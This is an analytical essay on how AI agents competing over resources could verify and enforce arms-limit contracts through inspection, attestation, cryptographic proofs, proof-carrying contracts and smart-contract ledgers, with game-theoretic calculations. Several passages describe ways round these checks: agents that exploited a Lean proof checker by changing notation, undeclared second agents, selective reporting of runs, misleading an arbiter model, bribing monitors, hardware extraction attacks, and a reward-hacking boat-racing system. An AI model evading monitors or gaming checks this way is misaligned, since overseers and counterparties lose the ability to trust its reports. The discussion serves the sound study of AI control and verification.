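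In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used more limited inspections instead. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

In the running example, suppose the limit is 12.5 units, and B inspects A and finds weak points that make B's arms twice as effective against A. By the same method as before, B's gain from breaking the limit rises from 25 units to 48. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, B's deposit has to rise from 50 to about 96. B could also demand better terms, since it would now win a fight two times out of three even if both agents kept to the limit.

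If A inspected B too and learned equally useful secrets, the effects would cancel out in the ratio form. In practice, the agent that attacked first might gain more from what it knew.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that monitors another can't commit not to exploit what it learns. B could commit by putting down a deposit, if it would then lose more than it gained by exploiting the information. Even if A's defences became worthless, B could gain at most 112.5 units from this prize, so a large enough deposit would restrain it. But B might also sell A's secrets or use them in other contests, and the deposit would have to cover those gains too.

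### How far this carries over to software

Inspection is riskier for software agents in one way, because the code B would read to check A's intentions is also the code it would attack. A list of software flaws is especially awkward to inspect. If A shows B its list, B can repair its own programs so that those flaws no longer work against it. But the list may also include flaws in programs that thousands of other agents use, and B could then attack all of them.

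Inspection is safer in another way, because the operators of a software inspector can let it report a single word and then delete the inspector, whereas a human inspector remembers what he has seen. This works only if both agents trust whoever runs the inspector. Coe and Vaynman see similar promise in third-party monitors for states, but the third party has to be impartial and secure. The United States reportedly used the United Nations inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence.

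Leskelä suggests that AI agents could use an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them. They would build it together so that none could secretly bias it, and it would verify commitments without punishing anyone. The arbitrator might take more resources than the agreements were worth, and a larger mind would not necessarily understand a smaller one. Leskelä points out that people still can't fully explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. Agents might instead rely on chains of trust. If A and C don't trust each other but both trust B, they can use B to verify their agreements.

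In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the trade-off to governments competing over AI. They agree with Vaynman and Volpe that controlling military AI in general is unlikely to work, but make an exception for projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a project would need enormous data centres that other countries could see from outside, and a government could keep them separate from its military computers. They admit this would change if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing.

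They also argue that verification could be far from perfect, because a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that no state would want to start one unless it thought others were racing. In the ratio-form contest, by contrast, A and B each gain by cheating even if they are sure the other is honest. Their arms may also need only a small amount of computing, which is hard to see from outside. Imperfect verification could be enough for them only if cheating also carried a penalty, such as the loss of a deposit.

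### Disclosing secrets only to an agent that is bound

If B could use its program to commit not to exploit what it learned, A could safely reveal more. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can make such commitments.

In their example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, but country 1 would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't guess. If country 2 is strong, it would like to prove it to get a better offer. But inspectors who assessed its army would also find the weak point, so it keeps them out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little and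 they go to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side submit a commitment device that sets what that side reveals and does, depending on the other side's device. Country 2's device would reveal the country's strength and weak point only if country 1's device committed country 1 to offering an agreed division and making no sneak attack. If country 1 submitted any other device, it would learn nothing and country 2 would punish it.

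They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player, given what it privately knows, at least as much as it could get if the others punished it without revealing their own private information. No other outcome can be an equilibrium. The supported outcomes include efficient ones, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, so the two countries can avoid war. Verifiable disclosure removes a restriction in an earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, which covered players who couldn't prove their private information and allowed only outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying about it.

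The theorem requires that players can prove their private information, so a player can stay silent but can't lie. The devices must be able to respond to one another, and the commitments must be binding. The players also need the same initial beliefs about what each might be hiding, and a shared source of random numbers. They don't need a third party to make decisions for them.

The devices in the proof cooperate only with particular other devices, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that check what the other programs do. Like Oesterheld's, these programs cooperate with a small probability ε without running the full check, which makes them slightly exploitable. If u is the largest payoff any player could get, a player can gain at most u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1) by submitting a different program. If u is 200 units, the most a player can gain is about 4 units when ε is 0.01 and about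 22 when ε is 0.05.

An agent that shows its code may also reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment where they can read each other's full code. The copies would report only the commitment devices' decisions. If either copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete everything inside it. When they wrote, DiGiovanni and Clifton thought no AI system had the transparency and commitment ability that their theorem assumes. They also warn that agents from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments.

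Conditional disclosure would make inspection less dangerous for A and B. A could show B its defences if B's program were bound not to attack them. The commitment would have to cover B's owner too, since the owner might otherwise pass what B had learned to another agent.

Conditional disclosure is less useful for finding hidden arms. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 2 can prove the army's strength and the weak point by letting inspectors in. A can prove in the same way that its declared machines hold no more than 12.5 units of arms, but not that it has no other machines. Attestation and cryptographic proofs might let A prove more about the declared machines while revealing less, but B would still need a way to find any undeclared ones.

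## Which technical means could prove compliance or block arming, and how do they fail?

A can show B what its declared machines are doing without letting B inspect them. It can provide evidence signed by the hardware or a mathematical proof of the computation, or let others rerun the program. A stricter arrangement would block forbidden actions before they happen. Either way, somebody has to protect the system from the agents it is supposed to restrain.

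### Evidence signed by hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that shields a program from everything else on the machine, including software the owner controls. When the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. After the program runs, the hardware signs a document containing this fingerprint and another for the input and output. B then computes the fingerprint of the program it expected, compares it with the program fingerprint in the document, and checks the signature with a key published by the chip maker or cloud company.

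In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this method to prove that a safety filter had checked an agent's replies. In 210 trials they altered the filter, the signed document or the reply, and verification caught every change. The protected agent was about a third slower, and its machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent. The language model, GPT-5.1, ran on its provider's servers, so the signature covered only the program that called it.

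Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a safety filter ran as proof of safety. Their filter caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can study its public code to find ways round it. An attested program that counts agent A's arms would have the same weakness. Agent B would know that the program had run, but not whether it had recognised all the arms A had bought.

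A can also have its web traffic notarised, which gives B a cryptographic record of what a provider's server replied. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) found in *VET Your Agent* that a notarised request typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary one. The overhead depends on the length of the exchange rather than the size of the model, so the method works with the largest commercial models, provided B trusts the company that runs them.

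### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A succinct proof is a short file showing that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Checking it takes much less work than running the program. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the model without revealing it, and each later proof refers to that commitment. B has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not A's hardware.

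Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that existing methods could handle models about the size of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. A later system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

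*Sable*, published in November 2026, has the newest figures. Its system can prove runs of a 32-billion-parameter model at a rate that works out to 15 to 24 seconds per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long per parameter and token, though part of the difference comes from Sable's faster hardware. Unlike Sable, another recent system called FlashProve produces zero-knowledge proofs. It also handles a much larger model, with similar proving time per active parameter.

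Proofs are much slower on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proof times of 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one, with only 16 tokens of context. Long contexts remain difficult, which is a problem for agents that keep long records of their work. Many systems also round the model's numbers to make the proof easier, so the proven output can differ slightly from the ordinary model's.

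B might also want to know how A trained its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The part of the work it covers took 16 to 131 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens, but a full training run uses far more text.

A faster method checks only a sample of the computation. A commits to a record of all the model's intermediate values, and B asks to see a random path through them. Making the commitment took about 6 milliseconds in the test where zkLLM took 388 seconds. But Allen and colleagues explain that this method reliably catches only a provider who ran a different model. It may miss one who fabricates the whole record, which A has a reason to do in an arms agreement.

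### Running the program again

In the third method, A posts its result with a deposit, and others have time to dispute it. If C posts a different result, a smart contract requires both to submit a fingerprint of the computer's memory halfway through the computation. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The contract repeats this until it has narrowed the dispute to a single instruction, which it can execute itself, and then penalises whoever was wrong. A computation of a billion steps would take about 30 rounds.

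Several ledgers already use this procedure for simple computations. If nobody disputes the result, the procedure adds little more than a checker's run and the waiting period. In principle, it works for a model of any size that the checker can run, but the checker needs both the program and its input, which A may want to keep secret.

Language models add another problem. Different graphics processors may add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so two runs can give different results even when nobody cheats. Engineers can keep the order of operations the same in every run or accept small differences. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how reliably they repeated their own answers.

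Zhou therefore treats repeated runs as statistical evidence. If A passes n random checks, B can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that A departs from its declared program in at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of cases. This limit is about 26 per cent after ten checks and 3 per cent after a hundred. A rate of 3 per cent might be acceptable for a company selling answers, but under full disarmament A needs to depart from its program only once to take the whole prize.

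| Method | Whom or what B must trust | Cost | Models it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | About a third slower in Jin and colleagues' test | That test covered a program calling GPT-5.1, not the model itself |
| Succinct proof | The mathematics and the proof checker | 15 to 24 seconds per thousand tokens with Sable | 32 billion parameters with Sable, and more with FlashProve |
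| Running it again | At least one honest checker | An extra run and a waiting period | Any model that the checker can obtain and run |

### The program that A doesn't mention

Even if B has perfect proof that A's declared agent holds no arms, A's owner could start a second agent on a rented machine, buy one unit of arms and net 199. The signatures and proofs B received would remain valid, because they cover only the declared agent's actions.

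Even a declared agent can change in ways that its credentials don't reflect. In one of Zhou's examples, an agent certified to write and test code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and under existing systems its certificate remains valid. Zhou proposes putting a fingerprint of the agent's full list of tools in the certificate, so that adding any tool invalidates the certificate. This covers tools that the declared agent adds, but not tools that a second agent has.

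Whoever runs an agent can also suppress its outputs or disclose them selectively, as Grigor and colleagues note. A's owner could run the agent a hundred times and send B the record of one peaceful run. A contract could discourage this by requiring evidence at fixed times and treating missing evidence as a breach, but it would still not detect arming by a second program.

Locking up the prize before either agent arms would reduce this danger, because A's hidden arms would then be useful only if they could defeat the system holding the prize.

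### A proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that controls everything an agent does under a contract. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through tools listed in the contract. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock carries out the action only if a small checking program accepts the proof. The parties use attestation to confirm that the Airlock is running the right software.

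The contract has clauses that must hold at every moment, and usually a goal that triggers payment. In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that an agreed judge rates at least 7 out of 10.

The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating yet, so there is no valid proof. The judge then gives the hotel a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating. Later, a message tells the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It doesn't need to detect the agency's motive or the fraudulent message.

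The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so that the agent can't substitute an easier one. Let v be what the agent can see, let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in state s, and let D(s, s′) mean that the action could lead from s to s′. Leaving aside delays, the agent must prove that:

for every s and s′, if View(s) = v, C(s) and D(s, s′), then C(s′)

The clauses must hold in every outcome that the tool's description allows, starting from any state the agent can't rule out. They must also hold in the middle of the action. The description must allow at least one outcome, because otherwise the agent could get an action approved just because the description didn't cover it.

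This is more flexible than a list of permitted actions. A limit of €600 a night would keep the trip within budget, but it would forbid one night at €900 followed by two at €500. The Airlock would allow those bookings because the agent can prove that each one keeps the total below €2,000.

A control routine keeps the contract while the agent is thinking. It can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Proofs have to allow for changes that happen while the routine runs. Once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa has been granted, the Airlock releases €300 from escrow without asking the family again. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass first, the family gets the money back.

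Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, suggests a related method that would let B check A's compliance without seeing A's records. It turns a rule into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. "And" becomes addition, and a requirement that two numbers be equal becomes the square of their difference. Suppose the rule is that A holds at most 12 units of arms and has deposited exactly 50. The first part gives 0 if A is within the limit and 1 if it isn't, and the second gives (deposit − 50)². The sum is zero only if A meets both requirements, and A can give B a succinct proof that the sum is zero. Gabbay notes that the proof doesn't show that the rule was the right one.

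### What the theorems promise

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the contract's start until it closes, whatever requests or false proofs the agent submits. Further theorems extend this result from the Airlock's records to the outside world, and to every possible agent, including a hostile one. The results depend on seven assumptions, each of which could fail in an arms agreement.

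| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets A prove something false |
| The tool descriptions cover everything that can happen | A cloud job starts other jobs that the description omits |
| The control routine starts the contract in compliance and can keep it there | It can't stop A's jobs fast enough |
| The Airlock runs as specified | A's owner tampers with the machine |
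| The records describe the world correctly | A provider under-reports A's computing |
| The clauses express the intended protection | The limit leaves out a kind of weapon |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds another network connection |

Under these assumptions, the parties have to trust the Airlock, the tools and the wording of the contract, all of which they can examine before they choose an agent. They don't have to trust the agent to be honest.

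The theorems also limit an ordinary contract to three outcomes: it never starts, the agent proves the goal and the Airlock begins payment, or the control routine ends it as agreed. If there is a deadline, payment or termination must begin by then. But the theorems don't guarantee that a bank will complete the payment or that the agent will find the proofs it needs in time. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their mathematics in Lean, but they leave it to later work to measure whether contracts and proofs take too many resources in practice.

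### An arms limit as a clause

One of the paper's examples is a budget for computing, which is easy to adapt to an arms limit. Let b be what A has already spent on arms, r the most that its running jobs can add per hour, and h the number of hours needed to stop them. With a limit of 12.5 units, the clause would be:

b + r × h ≤ 12.5

The term r × h reserves enough of the limit for an orderly shutdown. Suppose A's jobs use half a unit an hour and take up to an hour to stop. If the control routine checks once an hour, it can let them continue as long as A has used no more than 11.5 units. The jobs could then use half a unit before the next check and another half during shutdown, for a total of at most 12.5.

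Suppose A has spent 11.8 units and asks to start a second job at the same hourly cost. The left side would be 11.8 + 1 × 1, or 12.8, so A can't prove that the clause would still hold, and the Airlock refuses the request. A deposit alone would penalise A only after it had exceeded the limit.

The parties still need a way to decide which jobs count as arms under the clause. Ciliberto and colleagues would let them appoint an expert, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, to settle questions that no formula can, and treat its recorded answer as final. A could try to mislead the expert by describing an attack tool as maintenance software. The parties could test the expert on misleading descriptions before signing and forbid repeated requests for a better verdict, but they can't prove that its judgments are correct.

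The goal could be to keep spending within the limit until the agreed period ends. Once this goal was met, the Airlock would return A's deposit and pay A its share of the prize. The Airlock blocks breaches by the agent inside it, so the deposit would mainly cover what it can't block, such as arms that A's owner buys elsewhere.

### Binding both agents and their owners

Ciliberto and colleagues consider one agent under one contract and leave several agents that share resources to a second paper. An agreement between A and B would therefore extend their work. The two agents might each run in an Airlock, under contracts that refer to each other.

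The contracts would have to start together, or A could be bound while B was still free to arm. The control routine could ensure this by starting A's contract only once B's Airlock and deposit were in place. The parties would also need a rule for failures. If B's Airlock shut down, A would want to be released from the limit, but if a shutdown released A, B's owner might cause one deliberately to end the agreement.

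Combining the guarantees is harder when the agents share a resource, because each agent's proofs must allow for whatever the other might do in the meantime. Under the paper's method, separately verified tools can work together if neither causes changes that the other's description leaves out. Two agents drawing on the same account would break that condition unless the parties described the account as a single system.

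Owners are a bigger problem, because the theorems define the agent as only the processes that run for it. A second program started by A's owner is therefore part of the outside world. The Airlock can enforce a clause saying "the agent in this Airlock spends no more than 12.5 units on arms", but it couldn't guarantee a clause covering everything A's owner might buy anywhere, because the owner could break it while the Airlock was waiting. The Airlock can protect the prize from the owner's other programs only by taking custody of the prize.

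### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation relies on secrets inside the chip, and anyone who extracts them could sign evidence that a program ran when it did not. In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract protected secrets when the attacker has physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that recovers a root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server processors.

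Physical attacks matter especially for an arms agreement, because whoever has most to gain from false evidence may own the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both 2025 attacks largely to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only a change of hardware can fix. In the meantime, it recommends that a known organisation vouch for each machine, and notes that guarded data centres are more resistant. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also deals with assurance that a protected program is running in a data centre. AMD has introduced defences against some of these attacks.

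If A and B run their agents in a cloud company's data centre, neither owner can easily open the machines. But both owners then depend on the company's guards and employees, and ultimately on the police and courts that protect the building. This is still useful to two agents who can't enforce a contract on each other, but part of the enforcement comes from an ordinary outside authority.

### Flaws in the code

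A smart contract is public, so A can search it for mistakes before signing. Because A needs only one serious flaw, B has to know that none remains. Allen and colleagues report that researchers have tried many AI methods for finding faulty contracts, and that these work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. Much of that research used simple models, so it probably understates what current agents can do.

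Ciliberto and colleagues describe how AI agents exploited a system that accepted proofs in Lean. The agents changed the notation, so the checker accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. This is why the Airlock writes the statement itself. The parties can also require several independent checkers to accept each proof, so that a false proof gets through only if all of them are faulty.

Some contracts can also be changed after people have put money into them. Allen and colleagues describe organisations that run smart contracts by vote, often with votes in proportion to members' tokens. Members can buy votes, and some organisations have a small council that can overturn a decision if it suspects fraud. Such a council could rescue B's deposit after an attack, but A could also try to bribe its members or steal their keys. Making the contract unchangeable avoids this risk but also prevents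 repairs.

### The ledger and its sources

A ledger needs protection from its own operators. Sun and colleagues note that the operators who decide the order of transactions can see what others intend to do and insert their own transactions first. A party could also flood the network to block its rival's commitment or a report of its own breach.

An attacker who controls enough of the ledger could also reverse payments. The economist Eric Budish argued in 2018 that the running cost of a ledger like Bitcoin's must be large compared with what an attacker could gain from a single attack. Suppose an attack takes a day and costs about as much as honest operators earn that day. If they earn 1,000 units a day, an attack that steals 400 loses money, but one that steals 4,000 is worthwhile. Deterring the larger theft would mean paying operators four times as much every day, even if nobody ever attacked.

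Ledgers whose operators put down deposits partly address this problem. If the honest operators can identify the attackers and destroy their deposits, an attack costs much more than a day's income. This helps only if enough honest operators remain to carry out the penalty.

Even if the ledger is secure, a contract can act on false information from its oracle, the program that brings it outside data. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can prove which website a weather report came from, but not that it was raining. Similarly, an oracle could prove that a report came from the agreed monitor of A's arms, but not that the monitor was honest or that A hadn't broken into the monitor's systems.

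Using several monitors makes bribery harder. Suppose agent A would gain 100 units by breaking a ban on arms, and can bribe any monitor for 20. With one monitor, A makes a profit of 80. If the contract follows the majority of nine monitors, A has to bribe five for a total of 100, which leaves no profit. The monitors must be independent, since nine monitors that use the same software may all have the same flaw.

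### The enforcing system as a prize

The following original calculation uses the contest model to find when an agent would gain more by attacking the enforcing system than by complying. Suppose a contract holds the prize of 200 units and a deposit of 100 from each of two agents, 400 in all. If agent A complies, it receives its deposit and half the prize, or 200. If it captures the system, it takes all 400. Suppose also that others have spent D units on defence, and that A's chance of capturing the system with G units of arms is G / (G + D).

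Identifying attackers greatly reduces the defence needed to deter them. If A can fail without being identified, it risks only the arms it uses in the attack, and is deterred only if the defence, D, is at least 200. If A would be identified after a failed attack and also lose the 200 units it was due to receive, a D of about 34 is enough.

But a large system holds many contracts, and an attacker might be able to empty all of them.

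| What A can seize | Defence needed if a failed attack goes unpunished | Defence needed if A loses its 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| Its own contract | 200 | 34 |
| Its own contract and nine others like it | 3,800 | 2,400 |

Defending a system shared by ten pairs of agents can still be expensive if one attack can take everything. If the system had to spend 3,800 units on defence in each round of contracts, each pair would pay 380 to avoid spending 100 on arms. But if the defence lasts, the pairs pay only for its upkeep and the cost of tying up money. If these come to 1 per cent of the 3,800 units each round, each pair would pay about four units. Designers can also reduce the cost by separating contracts, so that someone who breaks into one can't reach the rest.

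If nobody defends the system, signing a contract makes A and B worse off. They would fight over 400 units instead of 200, and by the earlier formula each would spend 100 on arms. Each would expect to win 200 but have nothing left after subtracting its arms and deposit. Without a contract, each would have netted 50.

So code can take A and B out of anarchy for assets held by an enforcing system that neither agent can profitably attack. This may well be true of two small agents on a large, well-defended ledger. Two agents powerful enough to overwhelm the ledger would still be in anarchy, and putting their assets there would give them one more thing to fight over.

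## What do such contracts leave out, and what follows?

Even a ledger that neither agent can profitably attack enforces only the terms that A and B wrote. If they left out a weapon, a later contest or a second agent, the code still refunds both deposits, and the agents can keep arming without breaking the agreement.

### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would set out what each party must do and what it gets in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can rarely write one. In its example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and the seller doesn't mean to deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop.

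Contracts leave out some circumstances because they are unforeseen, unverifiable or too laborious to specify. Parties also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and can renegotiate then or let a third party decide. A party may also keep quiet to protect what it knows. Suppose A has found a way to crash B's servers that the draft contract doesn't mention. If A proposed banning this attack, B would learn of the weakness and fix it, so A has a reason to sign without mentioning it.

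*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, studies parties who can't describe future circumstances precisely enough for a court to verify which one has occurred. These parties can write rules for revising their contract later, but the paper shows that such rules have limited effect because the parties are always free to discard the contract and write another.

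Courts and customs fill many of the gaps in ordinary contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries. If someone puts a vase in her path, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she would have to pay for the damage or lose her reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. A smart contract is more like the robot's reward than the worker's contract. If A keeps to its limit on computing but pays a stranger to break into B's accounts, code with no clause about hired help would return A's deposit, even though a judge might decide that A had broken the agreement in substance.

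Executing the contract exactly doesn't help with this, and it may make things worse if the agents are good at finding gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall that OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise concludes that complete contracts are infeasible for AI systems, because nobody can list every possible outcome. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that their proofs can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. They suggest using reviewed templates, which should work for payments and bookings because people make them all the time, but arms limits between software agents have no such history.

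### A weapon missing from the list

The following original calculation shows the effect of leaving one weapon out of a contract. Suppose A and B know of a cheap weapon that costs one unit per unit of strength. Their contract doesn't cover a second, more expensive weapon, which costs four units per unit of strength. As before, they contest 200 units under the ratio form with m = 1.

Suppose the contract bans the cheap weapon completely. When both agents have strength G, a small increase in strength gains an agent 50/G units of the prize per unit added. Each agent buys the expensive weapon until this gain falls to the weapon's cost of 4 per unit of strength, which happens when G is 12.5. That much strength costs 4 × 12.5 = 50 units, so each agent spends exactly what it would have spent with no contract, and nets 50.

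Now suppose the contract lets each agent hold 12.5 units of the cheap weapon. An extra unit of strength then brings in only 4 more units of the prize, which is what a unit of the expensive weapon costs, so neither agent gains by buying any. Each spends 12.5 and nets 87.5.

| Limit on the cheap weapon | Strength bought with the dear weapon | Each spends | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 50 | 50 |
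| 5 | 7.5 | 35 | 65 |
| 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The ban saves the agents nothing and is also harder to enforce. An agent that secretly broke it by arming with 37.5 units of the cheap weapon would net 112.5 instead of 50. With certain detection, the deposit would therefore have to be 62.5 units, compared with 25 for the limit of 12.5.

The limit also protects B if only A knows about the expensive weapon. A tiny amount of that weapon would win A the whole prize if B were unarmed, but when B has 12.5 units of the cheap weapon, A does best by buying none of the expensive one.

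Economists have found the same pattern in employment contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. Paying teachers by their students' test scores encourages them to drill for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. In another example, a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs they need. A strict rule on what is easy to measure pushes effort into what is hard to measure, just as a ban on the cheap weapon pushes arms spending into other weapons.

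The right limit depends on the cheapest weapon that the contract misses. If that weapon costs c times as much as the listed one, the best limit is 50/c. A and B can't know c for a weapon they haven't thought of, but they can compare the losses from setting the limit too low and too high. When c is 4, an agent loses three units for each unit by which the limit is too low, because it replaces the listed weapon with one that costs four times as much. It loses only one unit for each unit by which the limit is too high. Agents that are unsure should therefore set the limit a little above their best guess.

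Resources with peaceful uses are the most troublesome substitutes, because their earnings offset part of their cost. Suppose some software costs eight units for each unit of strength, but also does four units' worth of ordinary work. Its net cost is four units per unit of strength, so it has the same effect as the expensive weapon in the table. If it did 7.5 units' worth of work, its net cost would be half a unit, less than that of the listed weapon. Limiting the listed weapon would then achieve nothing, because each agent would buy the software instead, up to a strength of 100, at a net cost of 50. Most of the arms that software agents could use also have ordinary uses, so a contract that lists only obvious weapons probably has gaps like this.

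### Broad standards and arbiters

The agents could add a general standard to their list, such as a ban on acquiring anything mainly to take the other agent's assets. Someone would then have to decide what falls under it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people accept incomplete contracts because they expect a neutral process to fill the gaps and can predict roughly how it will decide. An arbiter agreed on by A and B could fill the gaps in their contract.

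An arbiter can help a lot even if it misses many cases. Suppose it recognises the expensive weapon half the time, and the contract then fines the holder 12 units for each unit of strength. The fine raises the weapon's expected price from 4 to 10, so the agents can cut the limit on the cheap weapon to 5 without making the expensive one worth buying. Each then nets 95 instead of 87.5. The deposit that enforces this limit has to rise from 25 to about 47, because an agent gains more by cheating when its rival holds fewer arms.

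The arbiter's mistakes can easily cancel this benefit. Suppose each agent needs ordinary security tools that could pass for ten units of strength, and the arbiter wrongly counts them as arms one time in ten. The expected fine is 12 units, more than the 7.5 that the lower limit saves. A broad standard therefore works best when honest agents rarely need anything that looks like a weapon, or when they can get a ruling before they buy. But advance rulings let A submit one disguised weapon after another until the arbiter approves one. The contract could charge for each request or show every request to B, though B would then learn more about A's plans.

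A and B also have to decide whether the arbiter can change. Fixing it at signing, as Ciliberto and colleagues do with their language-model expert, stops either side from replacing it with a more favourable one. But an important reason for leaving a gap in the contract for a third party to fill is that the third party will know more later. A model fixed today would have to assess next year's weapons with no information about how they work beyond the evidence the parties submit. The agents could let an independent organisation update the model on a set timetable, but they would then have to trust that organisation.

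No rule about vases covers every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that breaking a vase might be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, and wrong again if the patients consider the vase sacred. They conclude that AI systems need to predict what a community would punish. An arbiter between A and B would need the same ability, but two agents from different owners and countries may not belong to the same community. Giving the arbiter worked examples of what counts as arms would help, as would having it explain its rulings so that both sides can predict the next one.

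Some unwritten decisions concern the prize itself. Suppose the 200 units are the value of servers that the contract holds in custody. The contract can't specify every decision about running them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from Hart, Moore and Sanford Grossman that joint profit is highest when the party whose unwritten decisions affect that profit most controls the asset. If A is much better at running servers, the agents could let A run them and have the code pay B half the income. A would then have a strong reason to hide income, so B would need some way to check the accounts.

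### Fighting now to avoid arming later

A contract can also leave out future arming. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period model, nobody can enforce an agreement about future arming, and this can lead two rational parties to war even when they know everything about each other.

Suppose A and B contest 200 units in each of two periods. In each period they arm, and then either split the surplus or fight. A fight in the first period eliminates the loser, and the winner takes the second prize as well, without arming again. But the damage lasts, so if a fraction s of the first prize survives the fight, the same fraction of the second is left.

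Take two agents that have already armed equally in the first period and care about both periods equally. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning 200s in both periods, for an expected total of 200s. If they settle, each gets 100 now. In the second period each gets another 100 but spends 50s on arms, as in the single contest with surplus-splitting. They therefore prefer to fight if

200s > 200 − 50s

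which means that s is above 0.8. If 90 per cent of the prize survives, fighting is worth 180 to each agent and settling only 155. If 70 per cent survives, fighting is worth 140 and settling 165. An agent may prefer war even though it has an even chance of being eliminated, because the winner never has to arm again.

More generally, if λ is the weight that the agents put on the second period, they prefer war when

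s > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2)

The threshold rises to 86 per cent with m = 1 and half as much weight on the future, and to 89 per cent with equal weight and m = 0.5. War is therefore more attractive when the agents care more about the future and when an advantage in arms counts for more.

An enforceable contract on second-period arms would remove this motive. The following original calculation adds a contract banning second-period arms to the example of the same two agents. If the contract is certain to hold, settling gives each agent 100 in each period, or 200 in total, and fighting yields less if it destroys anything. If the contract has only an even chance of holding, each agent expects to spend 25s on arms in the second period, and war is better when 200s > 200 − 25s.

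| Chance that the contract holds in the second period | Agents prefer war if more than this much survives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 100% | They never prefer war |

An unreliable contract may therefore do little for software agents, since they might destroy almost nothing when they seize each other's accounts. If 99 per cent of the prize survives a war, the contract needs about a 96 per cent chance of holding to prevent one. A positive limit helps less than a ban here, because each agent will still spend up to the limit later. Under a limit of 12.5, which works best against a weapon the contract leaves out, both agents prefer war when more than 94 per cent of the prize survives, even if the limit is certain to hold.

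The argument assumes that the loser is gone for good. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, extend it to two groups that contest a country's land over an indefinite horizon. The more the groups care about the future, the more likely war is to be the only equilibrium, even when a settlement would leave both better off. But they concede that if the loser could start another fight later, the winner would have to keep arming, and war could become less attractive. This may well apply to software agents. If B's owner can restore B from a backup and give it new funds, defeating B gives A only a brief peace, though the backup won't help much if the owner has no money left.

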